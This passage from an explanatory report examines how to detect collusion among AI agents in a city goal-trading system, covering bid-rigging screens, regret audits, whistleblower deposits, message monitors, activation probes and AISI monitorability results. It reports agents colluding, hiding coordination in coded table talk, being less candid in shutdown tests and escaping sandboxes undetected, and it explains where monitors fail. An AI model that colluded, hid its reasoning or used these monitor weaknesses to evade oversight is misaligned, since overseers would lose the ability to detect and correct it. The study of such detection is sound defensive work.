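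The rate at which authorities catch human cartels is also a benchmark for detection, and it is low. Imhof and colleagues cite estimates that authorities have about a 10% to 20% chance per year of detecting and convicting a cartel. At those rates, between a third and three fifths of cartels would survive for five years.

### How often screens are wrong

Investigators who can see the amounts of losing bids can use more informative screens. Colluding firms no longer base their bids only on their own costs, and their bids are typically closer together. Imhof, Viklund and Huber (2025), in *Catching Bid-rigging Cartels with Graph Attention Neural Networks*, trained a program on statistics of this kind. The program also links tenders that share bidders and are close in time, so a suspicious tender adds to the suspicion about similar ones.

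They tested the program on eight markets in Switzerland and the Japanese region of Okinawa, each time training it on the other seven. Its average accuracy was 91%, compared with 76% for an older method that judges each tender alone. The table gives the errors in the best market, the three worst and all eight combined:

| Market | Collusive tenders missed | Honest tenders flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Okinawa, largest contracts | 1 of 47 (2%) | 0 of 57 (0%) |
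| Okinawa, smallest contracts | 6 of 220 (3%) | 36 of 143 (25%) |
| Swiss C, where 44% of bids in rigged tenders were honest | 76 of 262 (29%) | 28 of 274 (10%) |
| Swiss D, where every firm colluded | 29 of 172 (17%) | 18 of 38 (47%) |
| All eight | 145 of 1,744 (8%) | 106 of 1,168 (9%) |

Some of the apparent false alarms may be correct. Earlier research suggests that bid rigging continued in parts of Okinawa after the investigation, in tenders that the test counts as honest.

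Swiss D most resembles a small goal-trading system. Only 17 firms were active there, so the tenders were similar and the program had few honest tenders for comparison. A city with three agents would have even less variety. When Imhof and colleagues added markets from Brazil, Finland and Sweden, average accuracy fell to 84%. The program also did poorly on an Ohio school-milk cartel, because the cartel had little effect on the spread of bids.

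*A Machine Learning Approach for Flagging Incomplete Bid-rigging Cartels* (2020) explains the misses in markets like Swiss C. Honest bids in a rigged tender blur the pattern that the colluders' bids would otherwise show. Calculating the statistics for every subgroup of bidders recovered some of that pattern and improved accuracy by 4 to 5 percentage points. A coalition of two agents among many honest ones would be hard to detect for the same reason.

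With these error rates, a larger share of flags would be wrong if collusion were rarer. About 60% of the tenders in the eight markets were collusive. If only 1 in 100 trades were, a program with the same error rates that examined 10,000 trades would catch 92 of the 100 collusive ones and flag about 900 honest ones, so about nine in ten flags would be wrong. A governance layer that automatically fined agents for every flag would mostly fine them for honest trades, so a flag should lead to a review instead.

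Auditors can also look for deals that fall just within a limit. Philippine district offices can approve projects only up to a set value, which rose to 150 million pesos in late 2022. Villamil and Kertész found that the number of contracts budgeted within 5% below that amount rose from at most 20 a year to 408 in 2024. In a goal-trading system, an auditor could check for trades whose effects land just above a floor or just below the point where human review begins. Such bunching doesn't prove collusion, but it suggests somebody is shaping deals to avoid scrutiny.

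### Auditing whether an agent did the best it could

A different kind of audit examines one seller at a time. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, treat a pricing program as non-collusive if it does about as well for itself as it could, given what its rivals are doing. A colluding seller passes up profit it could make by undercutting, and the audit measures that missed profit as regret:

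$$R = \max_{\sigma} \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[u_t(\sigma(p_t)) - u_t(p_t)\big].$$

Here $p_t$ is the price in round $t$, $u_t$ is the profit that a given price would have earned in that round, and $\sigma$ is a replacement rule such as "whenever you charged 0.60, charge 0.50 instead". *Colosseum*'s regret has the same basic form, but its researchers knew the scoring rules and could calculate what every alternative would have scored.

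The audit needs replacement rules because a weaker test, which only compares the seller's results with the best single price, is easy to pass. Suppose a seller recognises buyers who value the product little and charges them 0.30, but charges everyone else 0.66 in step with a rival. No single price would have earned more, so the seller passes the weaker test. But lowering only the 0.66 price to 0.60 would have earned more, and a test with replacement rules detects this.

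Sellers observe demand only at the price they charged. The original audit therefore requires a program to try every price occasionally, and gives more weight to the results of rarely tried prices. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) drops this requirement. Its audit assumes that demand at an untried price is the highest consistent with the data, and a seller passes only if its regret is low even under that assumption. Sellers with innocent reasons for never using certain prices can now pass.

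The auditor also has to know the seller's costs. In one of the papers' examples, a seller with a cost of 0.1 faces a rival with a cost of 0.2, and buyers' valuations are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Competition would lead to prices of about 0.50 and 0.55, but in simulations two learning programs usually settled at 0.60 and 0.65. The market's formulas give the first seller's options while its rival stays at 0.65:

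| First seller's price | Sales per 1,000 buyers | Profit at its true cost of 0.1 | Profit if its cost were 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 439 | 175.5 | 87.8 |
| 0.60 | 339 | 169.4 | 101.6 |

At its true cost, the seller gives up about 6 by charging 0.60. If its cost were 0.3, 0.60 would be the better price and its regret would be zero. An auditor who doesn't know the cost, and allows for one as high as 0.3, would pass the seller. In the simulated audits, the estimated regret was four times as high at the true cost as at an assumed cost of 0.3.

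TrafficCore could exploit the same weakness by exaggerating how much congestion harms it. A goal trade also creates regret by design, because one agent accepts a loss it could have avoided. The audit would have to count the promised compensation as part of that agent's payoff. An honest trade would then leave little regret, and a concession that no recorded debt explains would stand out. This could be a good way to find side agreements if the ledger puts a value on each debt.

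An organisation could run this audit on its own agent without access to anyone else's, which would suit a federation. But the audit needs a lot of data. With ten price levels, each tried at least 5% of the time, and a regret threshold of 5% of the highest price, the formula in the refined version needs about 290 million rounds to guarantee 95% confidence. An agent making five routine decisions a second would take almost two years to supply that many. Fewer may be enough in practice, because the guarantee covers the worst case and the simulations used only a million rounds, but storms are too rare to supply even a million. Like the screens, the audit takes no account of residents.

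### Confessions, penalties and separate roles

Screens produce suspicions, and investigators often need an insider to confirm them. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, review the measures authorities use against human collusion and ask how they might apply to agents. Under a leniency programme, the first cartel member to confess can escape punishment, so each member has to worry that another will confess first. The truck maker MAN avoided a fine of about 1.2 billion euros by revealing a cartel to the European Commission, which fined other members a total of 2.93 billion euros.

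The truck case shows that leniency can produce a confession, but not how many cartels leniency prevents. More confessions might even mean there are more cartels. Idowu and colleagues also cite research on US reward schemes suggesting that paying informants a share of the fines can substantially increase the number of useful tips.

An agent may not report a side agreement because it expects its partners to retaliate. Idowu and colleagues describe a proposal by Banerjee that addresses retaliation among pricing programs. The operator promises to make up the lost revenue of the first seller to cut its price, but only if the others punish it by cutting theirs. If the promise is believable, every seller has an incentive to defect first, and the operator never has to pay. A governance layer could likewise promise replacement trades to an agent that reports a side agreement, in case no other agent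 will then trade with it.

Penalties for human cartels fall on companies and sometimes on individuals. After two Australian waste companies agreed to raise prices, a court fined them A$30 million and A$3.5 million and banned their former chief executives from managing corporations for five years. In a simulation by Chica and colleagues, summarised by Idowu and colleagues, a large enough penalty on prices above the market average reduced collusion between learning programs almost to zero. The formula from which the programs learned included the penalty, so their learning always took it into account.

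The evidence on separating roles comes mostly from cases where the separation failed. In the Philippines, the competition authority found preliminary evidence that contractors had chosen winners in advance with the help of officials in the district office that awarded the contracts. This shows the danger of leaving oversight to people who may be involved, but not how much a separate overseer would have helped. Idowu and colleagues recommend that the team training agents for performance not control the thresholds for detecting collusion.

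### Whether agents report their partners

Two sets of experiments from 2026 give some idea of whether agents would inform on one another. In an exploratory test by Cahyono, GPT-6-Luna agents with a history of colluding approved a partner's work without having received its complete log in 50 of 60 cases. Fresh agents did so in 5 of 60. When an auditor then asked each agent whether the log had arrived, none lied to protect its partner.

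In the Hugging Face incident, by contrast, no agent told a human what was happening. The settings differ too much for a direct comparison, but the results suggest auditors should routinely ask agents specific questions instead of waiting for them to volunteer a report. The agents in Cahyono's test may have had little reason to lie, though. Models were much less candid in the shutdown experiments, where an honest report would have led to another agent being shut down.

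*Breaking the Secret* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can be paid to break up collusion. Each agent puts down a deposit when it joins the system. An agent that reports a conspiracy before any damage occurs receives the deposits of the others involved, and can remain anonymous. It must also stake a deposit of its own, which it loses if the report is false.

Without deposits, all the agents colluded. With a deposit of 1,000, ten times the pay for one task, no agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro colluded, but 63% of those running on DeepSeek-V3.2 still did. At that deposit, removing anonymity raised the DeepSeek figure to 85%. Removing the reward also increased collusion, and even with a deposit of 4,000, DeepSeek agents without a reward colluded in 53% of cases. When the models' choices were more random, collusion fell close to zero in all three models tested only with deposits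 of 3,000 to 4,000.

These results suggest that models respond to rewards and penalties when the rules spell them out. They don't show that the scheme would restore normal operation after collusion. Liu and colleagues report that it did, but in runs where they had designated one agent as the whistleblower in advance. The scheme also assumes an honest manager who can tell true reports from false ones by watching what the accused agents do next.

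How accurate the manager has to be depends on the size of the reward. If a false report names $m$ innocent agents, it gains $m$ deposits with probability $p$ and loses one deposit otherwise. Lying pays if

$$pm > 1-p, \qquad \text{that is, if} \qquad p > \frac{1}{m+1}.$$

A false accusation against one other agent is profitable only if it has a better than even chance of being believed, but an accusation against eleven needs only about an 8% chance. The bid-rigging program wrongly flagged 9% of honest tenders, so a manager with that error rate would make false accusations against that many agents profitable. Limiting the total reward would reduce this incentive.

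### Who is punished when an agent can be copied

A company that joins a cartel still exists, with the same owners and assets, when the fine arrives, but an AI agent might not. Idowu and colleagues point out that a developer could replace a sanctioned "Model A" with a "Model A.1" that differs in 1% of its parameters, and there is no agreed rule for deciding whether this is a new agent. If agents can start afresh, bans and reputations lose much of their force. So does leniency, which depends on the threat of later punishment.

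Changing names also weakens screens. Suppose TrafficCore's 20 losses in 30 trades appear under two names, with 10 losses in 15 trades each. Under equal odds, the chance of such a result rises from about 0.0002 for all 30 trades to about 0.009 for each name, so a screen that checks each name separately has much weaker evidence from the same trades.

Retraining is more useful than a fine because it may remove a collusive habit, which a fine cannot do. But retraining may destroy evidence, so an operator should keep a copy of the old model and its records. It is hard to work out which part of an agent's training led to collusion. An agent may also have learned to collude without anything in it that corresponds to knowing that it colludes, and Idowu and colleagues note that such an agent would have nothing to confess.

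Penalties should fall mainly on the organisation that deploys the agent. Idowu and colleagues warn that this may be unfair when the organisation did not program the behaviour. However, the organisation chose the agent, set its goals and may have profited from the collusion. It also can't escape a fine by renaming its software. Fines work best when the agents belong to separate organisations. If one city owns all the agents, a fine only moves money between departments, so the city would do better to restrict the agent's permissions and hold a named manager responsible.

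Overseers need to know which organisation stands behind each agent. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance*, a memo published in September 2026, calls for standard agent identities and registries of models. For goal trading, a registry should also pass an agent's debts and sanctions on to its successor. Idowu and colleagues suggest changing agents' names regularly so that they can't form lasting partnerships. An overseer could do both by keeping a record of the real identities and showing agents only temporary names, although agents might still recognise a partner by the debt it owes.

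Separate roles carry over to agents most easily, because an independent overseer works the same way whether or not the agents have been copied or retrained. Leniency carries over least well, because it requires an agent that knows it has colluded and has something to lose later.

### The Gradient Institute's controls

In their Gradient Institute report, Reid and colleagues list controls against collusion among agents from different organisations. They describe how each would work but do not test them. Experiments by others come close to testing some of them:

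| Control | Closest test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| let agents exchange only structured messages | Agrawal and colleagues' double auctions | less coordination when experimenters restricted and monitored messages |
| monitor messages and written reasoning | *Colosseum*'s audit of a private channel | a smaller advantage for the coalition |
| check whether agents behave differently when told that nobody is watching | the shutdown experiments | some models did |
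| search all agents' behaviour for patterns and suspend suspects automatically | Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' enforced rules | less division of the market, unclear benefit to customers |
| monitor files, images, code and the timing of actions | none found | |
| make controls compulsory and require organisations to share monitoring data | none found | |

Reid and colleagues also recommend examining models' internal states, which researchers have begun to test on collusion.

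In Cahyono's exploratory tests, agents with a history of colluding approved only 4 of 60 pieces of work when no messages or logs could pass between agents. This control is easy to apply and appears powerful, but it would also prevent goal trading, which needs some communication. As a compromise, agents could exchange proposals with fixed fields for the action, the effects and the compensation, but no free text. They could still collude through the numbers they enter in those fields.

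The search for patterns would need the most adaptation, because honest goal trades would also show the patterns Reid and colleagues suggest looking for, which are bids that reinforce one another and responses that move together. For shared resources, they advise keeping the thresholds that trigger an automatic response secret, so that agents can't aim just below them. The rulebook in the enforced-rules experiment was public, which makes penalties easier to predict and contest. A city could combine the two by publishing its prohibitions and penalties while keeping secret the statistical thresholds that start a review.

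The two rows without a test matter most when agents from different organisations trade, because an owner that profits from its agent's collusion may withhold incriminating data. An experiment could give several organisations' agents a profitable way to collude and compare voluntary with compulsory data sharing.

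## Tests of monitors that read agents' messages and internal states

A side agreement between FloodCore and TrafficCore would not appear in the trade record, so a screen of that record could detect it only through its effects. A monitor might find it sooner by reading the agents' messages and the reasoning they write before acting, since they may mention the agreement there. Even if they write nothing about it, the model behind each agent has to compute the agent's choices, and its internal states may contain traces of the agreement.

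### Scoring messages

The simplest monitor is another language model that reads the agents' conversation and answers a question such as "Is agent B secretly coordinating with anyone?" The probability it gives to "yes" is the suspicion score, and a score above a set threshold raises an alarm. Lowering the threshold catches more collusion but flags more innocent agents.

Suppose a monitor gives three collusive trades scores of 90, 60 and 30, and three honest trades scores of 50, 20 and 10. A threshold of 55 catches two of the collusive trades and flags no honest ones. A threshold of 25 catches all three but also flags one honest trade, a false-positive rate of 33%. Researchers often summarise performance across all thresholds in one number, the AUROC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen collusive case scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Here the collusive trade scores higher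 in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. A monitor with a high AUROC can still perform poorly at very low false-positive rates, which are the ones that matter in a system with thousands of trades. Researchers also have to decide what counts as a catch. *Who Else Is In?* (2026) counts a successful covert contact between two agents as detected if the monitor flags at least one of them.

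*Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, a study led from the University of Oxford, shows how much a message monitor depends on what it knows beforehand. Rose, Cullen and colleagues had groups of four agents play blackjack. In 20 games, one agent kept track of the cards and used ordinary table talk to tell a partner when to bet more, in a code the two had invented for that game. In another 20 games, everyone played honestly. Language models then read the table talk:

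| Monitor | What it received beforehand | Collusive games flagged (of 20) | Honest games flagged (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | a general instruction to look for anything suspicious | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen3-32B | a description of the card-counting threat | 3 | 0 |
| Qwen3-32B | the description and examples of card counting | 2 | 0 |
| Qwen3-32B | examples of collusion in committees | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | a general instruction | 20 | 20 |
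| Claude Sonnet 5 | a description of the threat | 19 | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | the description and examples of card counting | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | examples of collusion in committees | 11 | 0 |

Claude Sonnet 5 made no mistakes as a judge when it had examples of the right scheme. Cullen's statement in Oxford Engineering's *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?* that the model "did not produce useful results" is true of the version given only a general instruction. The operators of a governance layer would rarely have such examples, because they can't know in advance which scheme their agents will try. The last row is therefore the fairest guide, and catching 11 of 20 without a false alarm would be useful. But 20 honest games are too few to establish a low false-positive rate. A monitor that wrongly flags one honest game in ten would still make no errors on 20 of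 them about 12% of the time.

Sometimes the messages contain too little evidence for any reader to detect collusion. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) simulated committees of three to eight agents that discuss a question for four rounds and then vote. In 1,000 runs, some members had secret instructions to push the option the evidence did not support. In 57% of these attempts, no colluder argued for that option in public before the vote. Two language-model judges, with the threshold set to flag 1% of honest committees, caught 10% and 25% of the attempts.

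The two judges' AUROC rose from 0.67 to 0.97 when they read the transcripts after the vote, because the votes revealed the outcome. A rule that flagged any committee in which someone voted for the wrong option reached 0.99. Tests of monitors for goal trades should therefore score the monitor before the trade takes effect, because a later score provides little evidence of whether the monitor could have prevented it.

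Messages can also raise suspicion about plans that come to nothing, since in *Colosseum* agents that talked about colluding often gained little from it.

### Reading the numbers inside a model

A language model processes text by turning it into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforming them layer by layer. In Qwen3-32B, each list has 5,120 numbers. A probe is a small classifier that looks for a pattern in these numbers. Rose and colleagues built theirs in four steps:

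1. Let some agents collude while others act honestly, and record each agent's activations at the end of its public messages.
2. Rescale each number so that its average is 0 and its typical spread is 1.
3. Use logistic regression, a standard statistical method, to find the weights that best separate colluders from honest agents.
4. Score a new agent by multiplying each of its numbers by the matching weight and adding up the results.

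In symbols, agent $j$ with rescaled activations $z_j$ gets the score

$$s_j = z_j \cdot d = \sum_k z_{jk}\, d_k,$$

where $d$ is the list of weights. If there were only two numbers, with weights 0.6 and 0.8, an agent with activations of 2 and 1 would score 2.0. An agent with activations of 0.5 and −0.5 would score −0.1.

Because collusion involves more than one agent, the monitor then has to combine the scores. Suppose it observes two groups of four:

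| Group | A | B | C | D | Highest score | Average of top two minus average of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| two colluders, two honest agents | 2.0 | 1.8 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| four honest agents discussing a fraud case | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 0.2 |

The highest score is the same in both groups, so it can't distinguish them. The difference between the top two scores and the other two does distinguish them, because the topic raises every agent's score while collusion raises only the colluders'. But this comparison assumes that exactly two agents collude, and it would miss a plot that included all four. Mohsin and Rahman relax the assumption of two colluders with a statistic that compares every possible subgroup with the remaining agents, although it also needs at least one honest agent for contrast.

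Rose and colleagues tested both of these rules and three others. Of those three, one combines several measures of how unevenly suspicion is spread across the group, another feeds all the agents' activations into a second classifier, and the last measures how similarly the agents represent the conversation internally. They doubt that any single rule is best in every case, because the right choice depends on how many agents collude and how strongly the collusion shows.

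### How probes handled unfamiliar collusion

Rose and colleagues trained the probes on 50 committee scenarios in 17 fields, such as medicine, auditing and hiring. In one, a hospital committee decides which of two patients should receive a liver. Two of its four members have secret instructions to favour the patient backed by the hospital's largest benefactor. The colluders first talk in private, then all four members discuss the case for three rounds and vote. Not every pair followed the instructions, so the researchers kept only the 36 collusive runs in which both colluders visibly coordinated and voted as instructed.

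To test the probes on familiar collusion, the researchers trained them on 16 fields and tried them on the remaining one. They then applied the probes without retraining to blackjack and to six other kinds of teamwork: code review, stock recommendations, a software pipeline, a shared knowledge base, a research report and news coverage. In these, two agents might, for example, slip a flaw past the reviewers or slant a report. The table shows the AUROC of the best of the five rules in each case, with the worst in brackets:

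| Model behind the agents | Committees | Six other kinds of teamwork | Blackjack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1.00 (0.97) | 0.93 (0.73) | 1.00 (0.99) |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.00 (1.00) | 0.88 (0.48) | 1.00 (0.99) |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 1.00 (0.95) | 0.86 (0.58) | 1.00 (0.76) |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.00 (0.91) | 0.72 (0.56) | 0.99 (0.40) |

GPT-OSS-20B produced usable collusion in only three of the six kinds of teamwork. The blackjack results are remarkable because the probes had not been trained on any card game, and an uninformed reader could learn almost nothing from the table talk.

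The best figures, however, overstate how well the method works, because the researchers could see which rule had performed best, while a city would have to choose one beforehand. The measure of how similarly agents represent the conversation did best for GPT-OSS-20B on the six kinds of teamwork, but for Qwen3-32B it was no better than guessing.

At a false-positive rate of 1%, the best rule caught only 38% of the collusion in those six kinds of teamwork. With only 36 honest runs, a 1% limit allows no false alarms, and a monitor that raised none could still have a true false-positive rate as high as 8%. Collusion was also harder to detect in larger groups. The best AUROC for Qwen3-32B on these tasks fell from 0.88 with two colluders among four agents to 0.64 with two among eight.

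Nobody would instruct FloodCore to collude, so the study's tests on uninstructed agents matter most for goal trading. In one, two agents had to accept or reject each other's work, but a fault kept them from sending each other enough information to check it. In 229 of 480 rounds, at least one agent accepted anyway. Three of the five rules did no better than chance at picking out these rounds, and the best reached 0.73. Rose and colleagues acknowledge that some agents may have judged badly rather than colluded.

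They also report that the agents' written verdicts and reflections revealed coordination in only 2 of the 229 rounds. Mohsin and Rahman found that text did reveal collusion in episodes from the experiment on which this test was modelled. A simple word-counting program reached 0.89 on those episodes, while their probe was at chance, because the agents colluded openly in their channel. The results may differ because the Oxford check covered only what agents wrote to justify their decisions, not everything they said to each other.

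### Instructions, decisions and honest deals

In the committee scenarios, every colluder had received instructions to collude and no honest agent had. A probe could therefore succeed by recognising the instructions, without detecting whether an agent had decided to follow them. Mohsin and Rahman checked this by adding agents that received the same secret instructions and a note saying they had decided not to go along. These agents then refused in private.

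A probe built with the Oxford method could not separate these refusers from colluders at all (AUROC 0.46). Mohsin and Rahman then trained a probe with refusers, and several other kinds of innocent agent, labeled as honest. It caught 86% of attempts at a false-positive rate of 1%, far more than any monitor that read messages. But when they removed the instructions from the text and rescored the same messages, its AUROC for telling colluders from refusers dropped from 1.00 to 0.61. The probe also flagged 59% of the cases in which agents had kept the instructions but never acted on them.

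Removing the instructions gives the probe unfamiliar input, which could explain part of the drop. Mohsin and Rahman therefore gave other agents identical instructions and let each decide whether to join. A probe trained on those choices can't rely on the instructions, because they were the same for every agent. It caught 45% of attempts at the same false-positive rate, so a model's activations do seem to contain some information about its decision. More training examples did not improve the probe.

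This probe's worst false alarms came from agents that had coordinated honestly in private. It responded more to private agreement than to bad intent. Another published detector, which Mohsin and Rahman rebuilt from its description, flagged 88% of colluders but also 76% of honest coordinators. Goal trading consists of private agreements, so probes like these might flag every ordinary trade between FloodCore and TrafficCore. A more suitable probe would have to be trained to distinguish agents that record their deals from agents that make the same deals without recording them, and none of these studies trained one.

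Mohsin and Rahman got a more encouraging result when they trained the collusive goal into some agents' models instead of putting it in instructions. An agent that learns over many trades to favour its partner would be more like these agents than like agents with secret orders. The probe that had caught 86% of instructed attempts separated the agents trained to collude from those with honest training almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.995. However, its old threshold no longer worked, because it also flagged 21% of the groups with honest training.

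The agents in these studies ran on models with 14 to 70 billion parameters, except in one small test that used a model with 120 billion. These models are well below the frontier of late 2026, and the results may not hold for stronger ones.

### Who can look inside every agent

A probe needs access to a model's activations, and a rule that compares agents needs access to the activations of every agent it compares. Rose and colleagues consider this access realistic when a company runs its own agents, when models are tested before release, when models are openly available, and when providers monitor the models they rent out. A city that ran open models on its own computers would have this access. A city that rented closed models would have to ask the provider to run the probes.

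Organisations in a federation can't normally inspect one another's agents. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (2026) therefore limits the monitor to messages, records of tool use, and timing. Each organisation could instead run a probe on its own agent and share only the score. But an organisation that profits from the collusion could report a low score, and one false score can hide the difference between colluding agents and the others.

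Running FloodCore and TrafficCore on different models, as advised, also makes probes harder to use. Each model has its own internal numbers, and the Oxford team trained a separate probe for each. An auditor could not compare a score of 2.0 from one model with 1.8 from another until someone had used honest trades by both agents to put the scores on a common scale.

### Ten collusive trades in 10,000

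Because collusion is rare, most of the monitors' alarms are false, as with the bid-rigging screens. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 trades are collusive, and that a monitor catches 40% of collusive trades and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. It raises 4 true alarms and about 500 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is correct. If an official needs 15 minutes to review each alarm, reviewing them all takes about 126 hours. At five routine decisions a second, the agents would generate that much work roughly every half hour.

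A further check on the flagged trades can shrink the pile, depending on how good it is and whether it makes the same mistakes:

| Arrangement | Collusive trades flagged (of 10) | Honest trades flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| one monitor | 4 | 500 | 0.8% |
| plus an independent check with the same error rates | 1.6 | 25 | 6% |
| plus an independent check that catches 80% and wrongly flags 1% | 3.2 | 5 | 39% |
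| plus a check that catches 40% but repeats half of the monitor's false alarms | 1.6 | 250 | 0.6% |

Requiring an independent check with the same error rates to confirm each of the monitor's flags cuts the review to about seven hours, but it also discards more than half of the true alarms. If the check shares too many errors with the monitor, the remaining flags are even less reliable than the monitor's flags alone. Flagging every trade that either the monitor or the check flags would catch 6.4 of the 10 collusive trades if the two are independent, but it would also raise about 970 false alarms.

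As with Drexler's critics, the benefit of combining monitors depends on their independence, and two language models may misread the same messages. A probe and a message monitor differ more, but Mohsin and Rahman cite earlier work in which probes reacted to honest text that merely discussed deception, and a language model could easily make the same mistake. It would be better to pair either one with traffic counts on the diversion route or a screen of the trade record, because these don't depend on the agents' messages or internal states.

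Auditors can also reduce false alarms by judging a pair of agents over many trades. The Oxford paper describes a family of methods for doing this, though the team has not yet tested them at scale. At the error rates above, the monitor flags 40% of collusive trades and 5% of honest ones, so a flag is 8 times as likely for a collusive trade as for an honest one, and the absence of a flag is 0.63 times as likely (60% against 95%). The auditor gives each pair a starting score of 1, then multiplies it by 8 after every flagged trade and by 0.63 after every unflagged one. If the alarm sounds when the score reaches 100, an honest pair has at most a 1% chance of ever triggering it, however long the pair keeps trading. Three flags in a row at the start are enough to trigger the alarm, and a pair that colludes in every trade would typically trigger it after about ten trades.

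The guarantee fails if the monitor's errors cluster. If FloodCore's messages about storms always look suspicious, one stormy week could lead an auditor to conclude that an honest pair of agents is colluding. Evidence also won't build up against two agents that collude in one trade out of fifty. Still, this approach suits routine trades, where an auditor can collect ten cases in seconds.

All these calculations depend on knowing the monitor's error rates, which change with the setting. Mohsin and Rahman set a threshold for 1% false alarms on committees and then applied it to code reviews, where the rate was 2.5%. When they set the threshold on code reviews and applied it to committees, the rate was 4%. At that rate, 10,000 trades would produce about 400 false alarms instead of 100. A city can correct this by resetting the threshold using trades it knows to be honest.

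The share of collusion that a monitor misses is harder to establish, because the missed cases are unknown. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a monitor for cheating in its own tests, and staff compared the monitor's results with cases they had found by hand. They treat its counts as a lower limit. A governance layer could do the same, or it could plant unrecorded deals and check how many the monitor catches, as it might to test an overseer.

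### Reasoning that models no longer write down

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and monitors can read it. In the Hugging Face incident, investigators relied heavily on this written reasoning to work out why agents had joined the attack. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers from several organisations, recommended searching written reasoning for signs of an intent to misbehave, and warned that this might not remain possible.

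Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report for AISI that by December 2026 many of the properties that make agents possible to monitor were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. The Chinese news site ifeng Tech (2026), in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model managed only problems that would take about 6 minutes.

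Few side agreements would need that much thought. FloodCore could work out that being lenient about TrafficCore's figures today will probably earn it leniency tomorrow, and this would take much less thought than a 40-minute problem, perhaps less than a 6-minute one. The finding does not show that agents do this, but an auditor can no longer take clean written reasoning as good evidence that an agent considered nothing else.

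Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when asked, though they still struggle to do this over tens of thousands of words. Taylor and colleagues tested this only with explicit instructions, so they did not measure how often models leave content out unprompted.

AISI also tested monitors that see an agent's actions but not its reasoning. Researchers asked models to escape from simulated sandboxes, environments that restrict what a program can reach. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. The researchers used a pre-release version of the model with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated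 actions.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes reading both actions and reasoning as the typical way for one AI system to monitor another. Reasoning matters more when agents trade goals, because a collusive trade can involve the same actions as an honest one. If written reasoning becomes less informative, a governance layer could instead require every concession to include a calculation showing the forecast used, the expected loss and what is owed in return. A simple program could then recompute it from independent data. This would show whether the figures behind a concession by TrafficCore were right, but not why TrafficCore made it.
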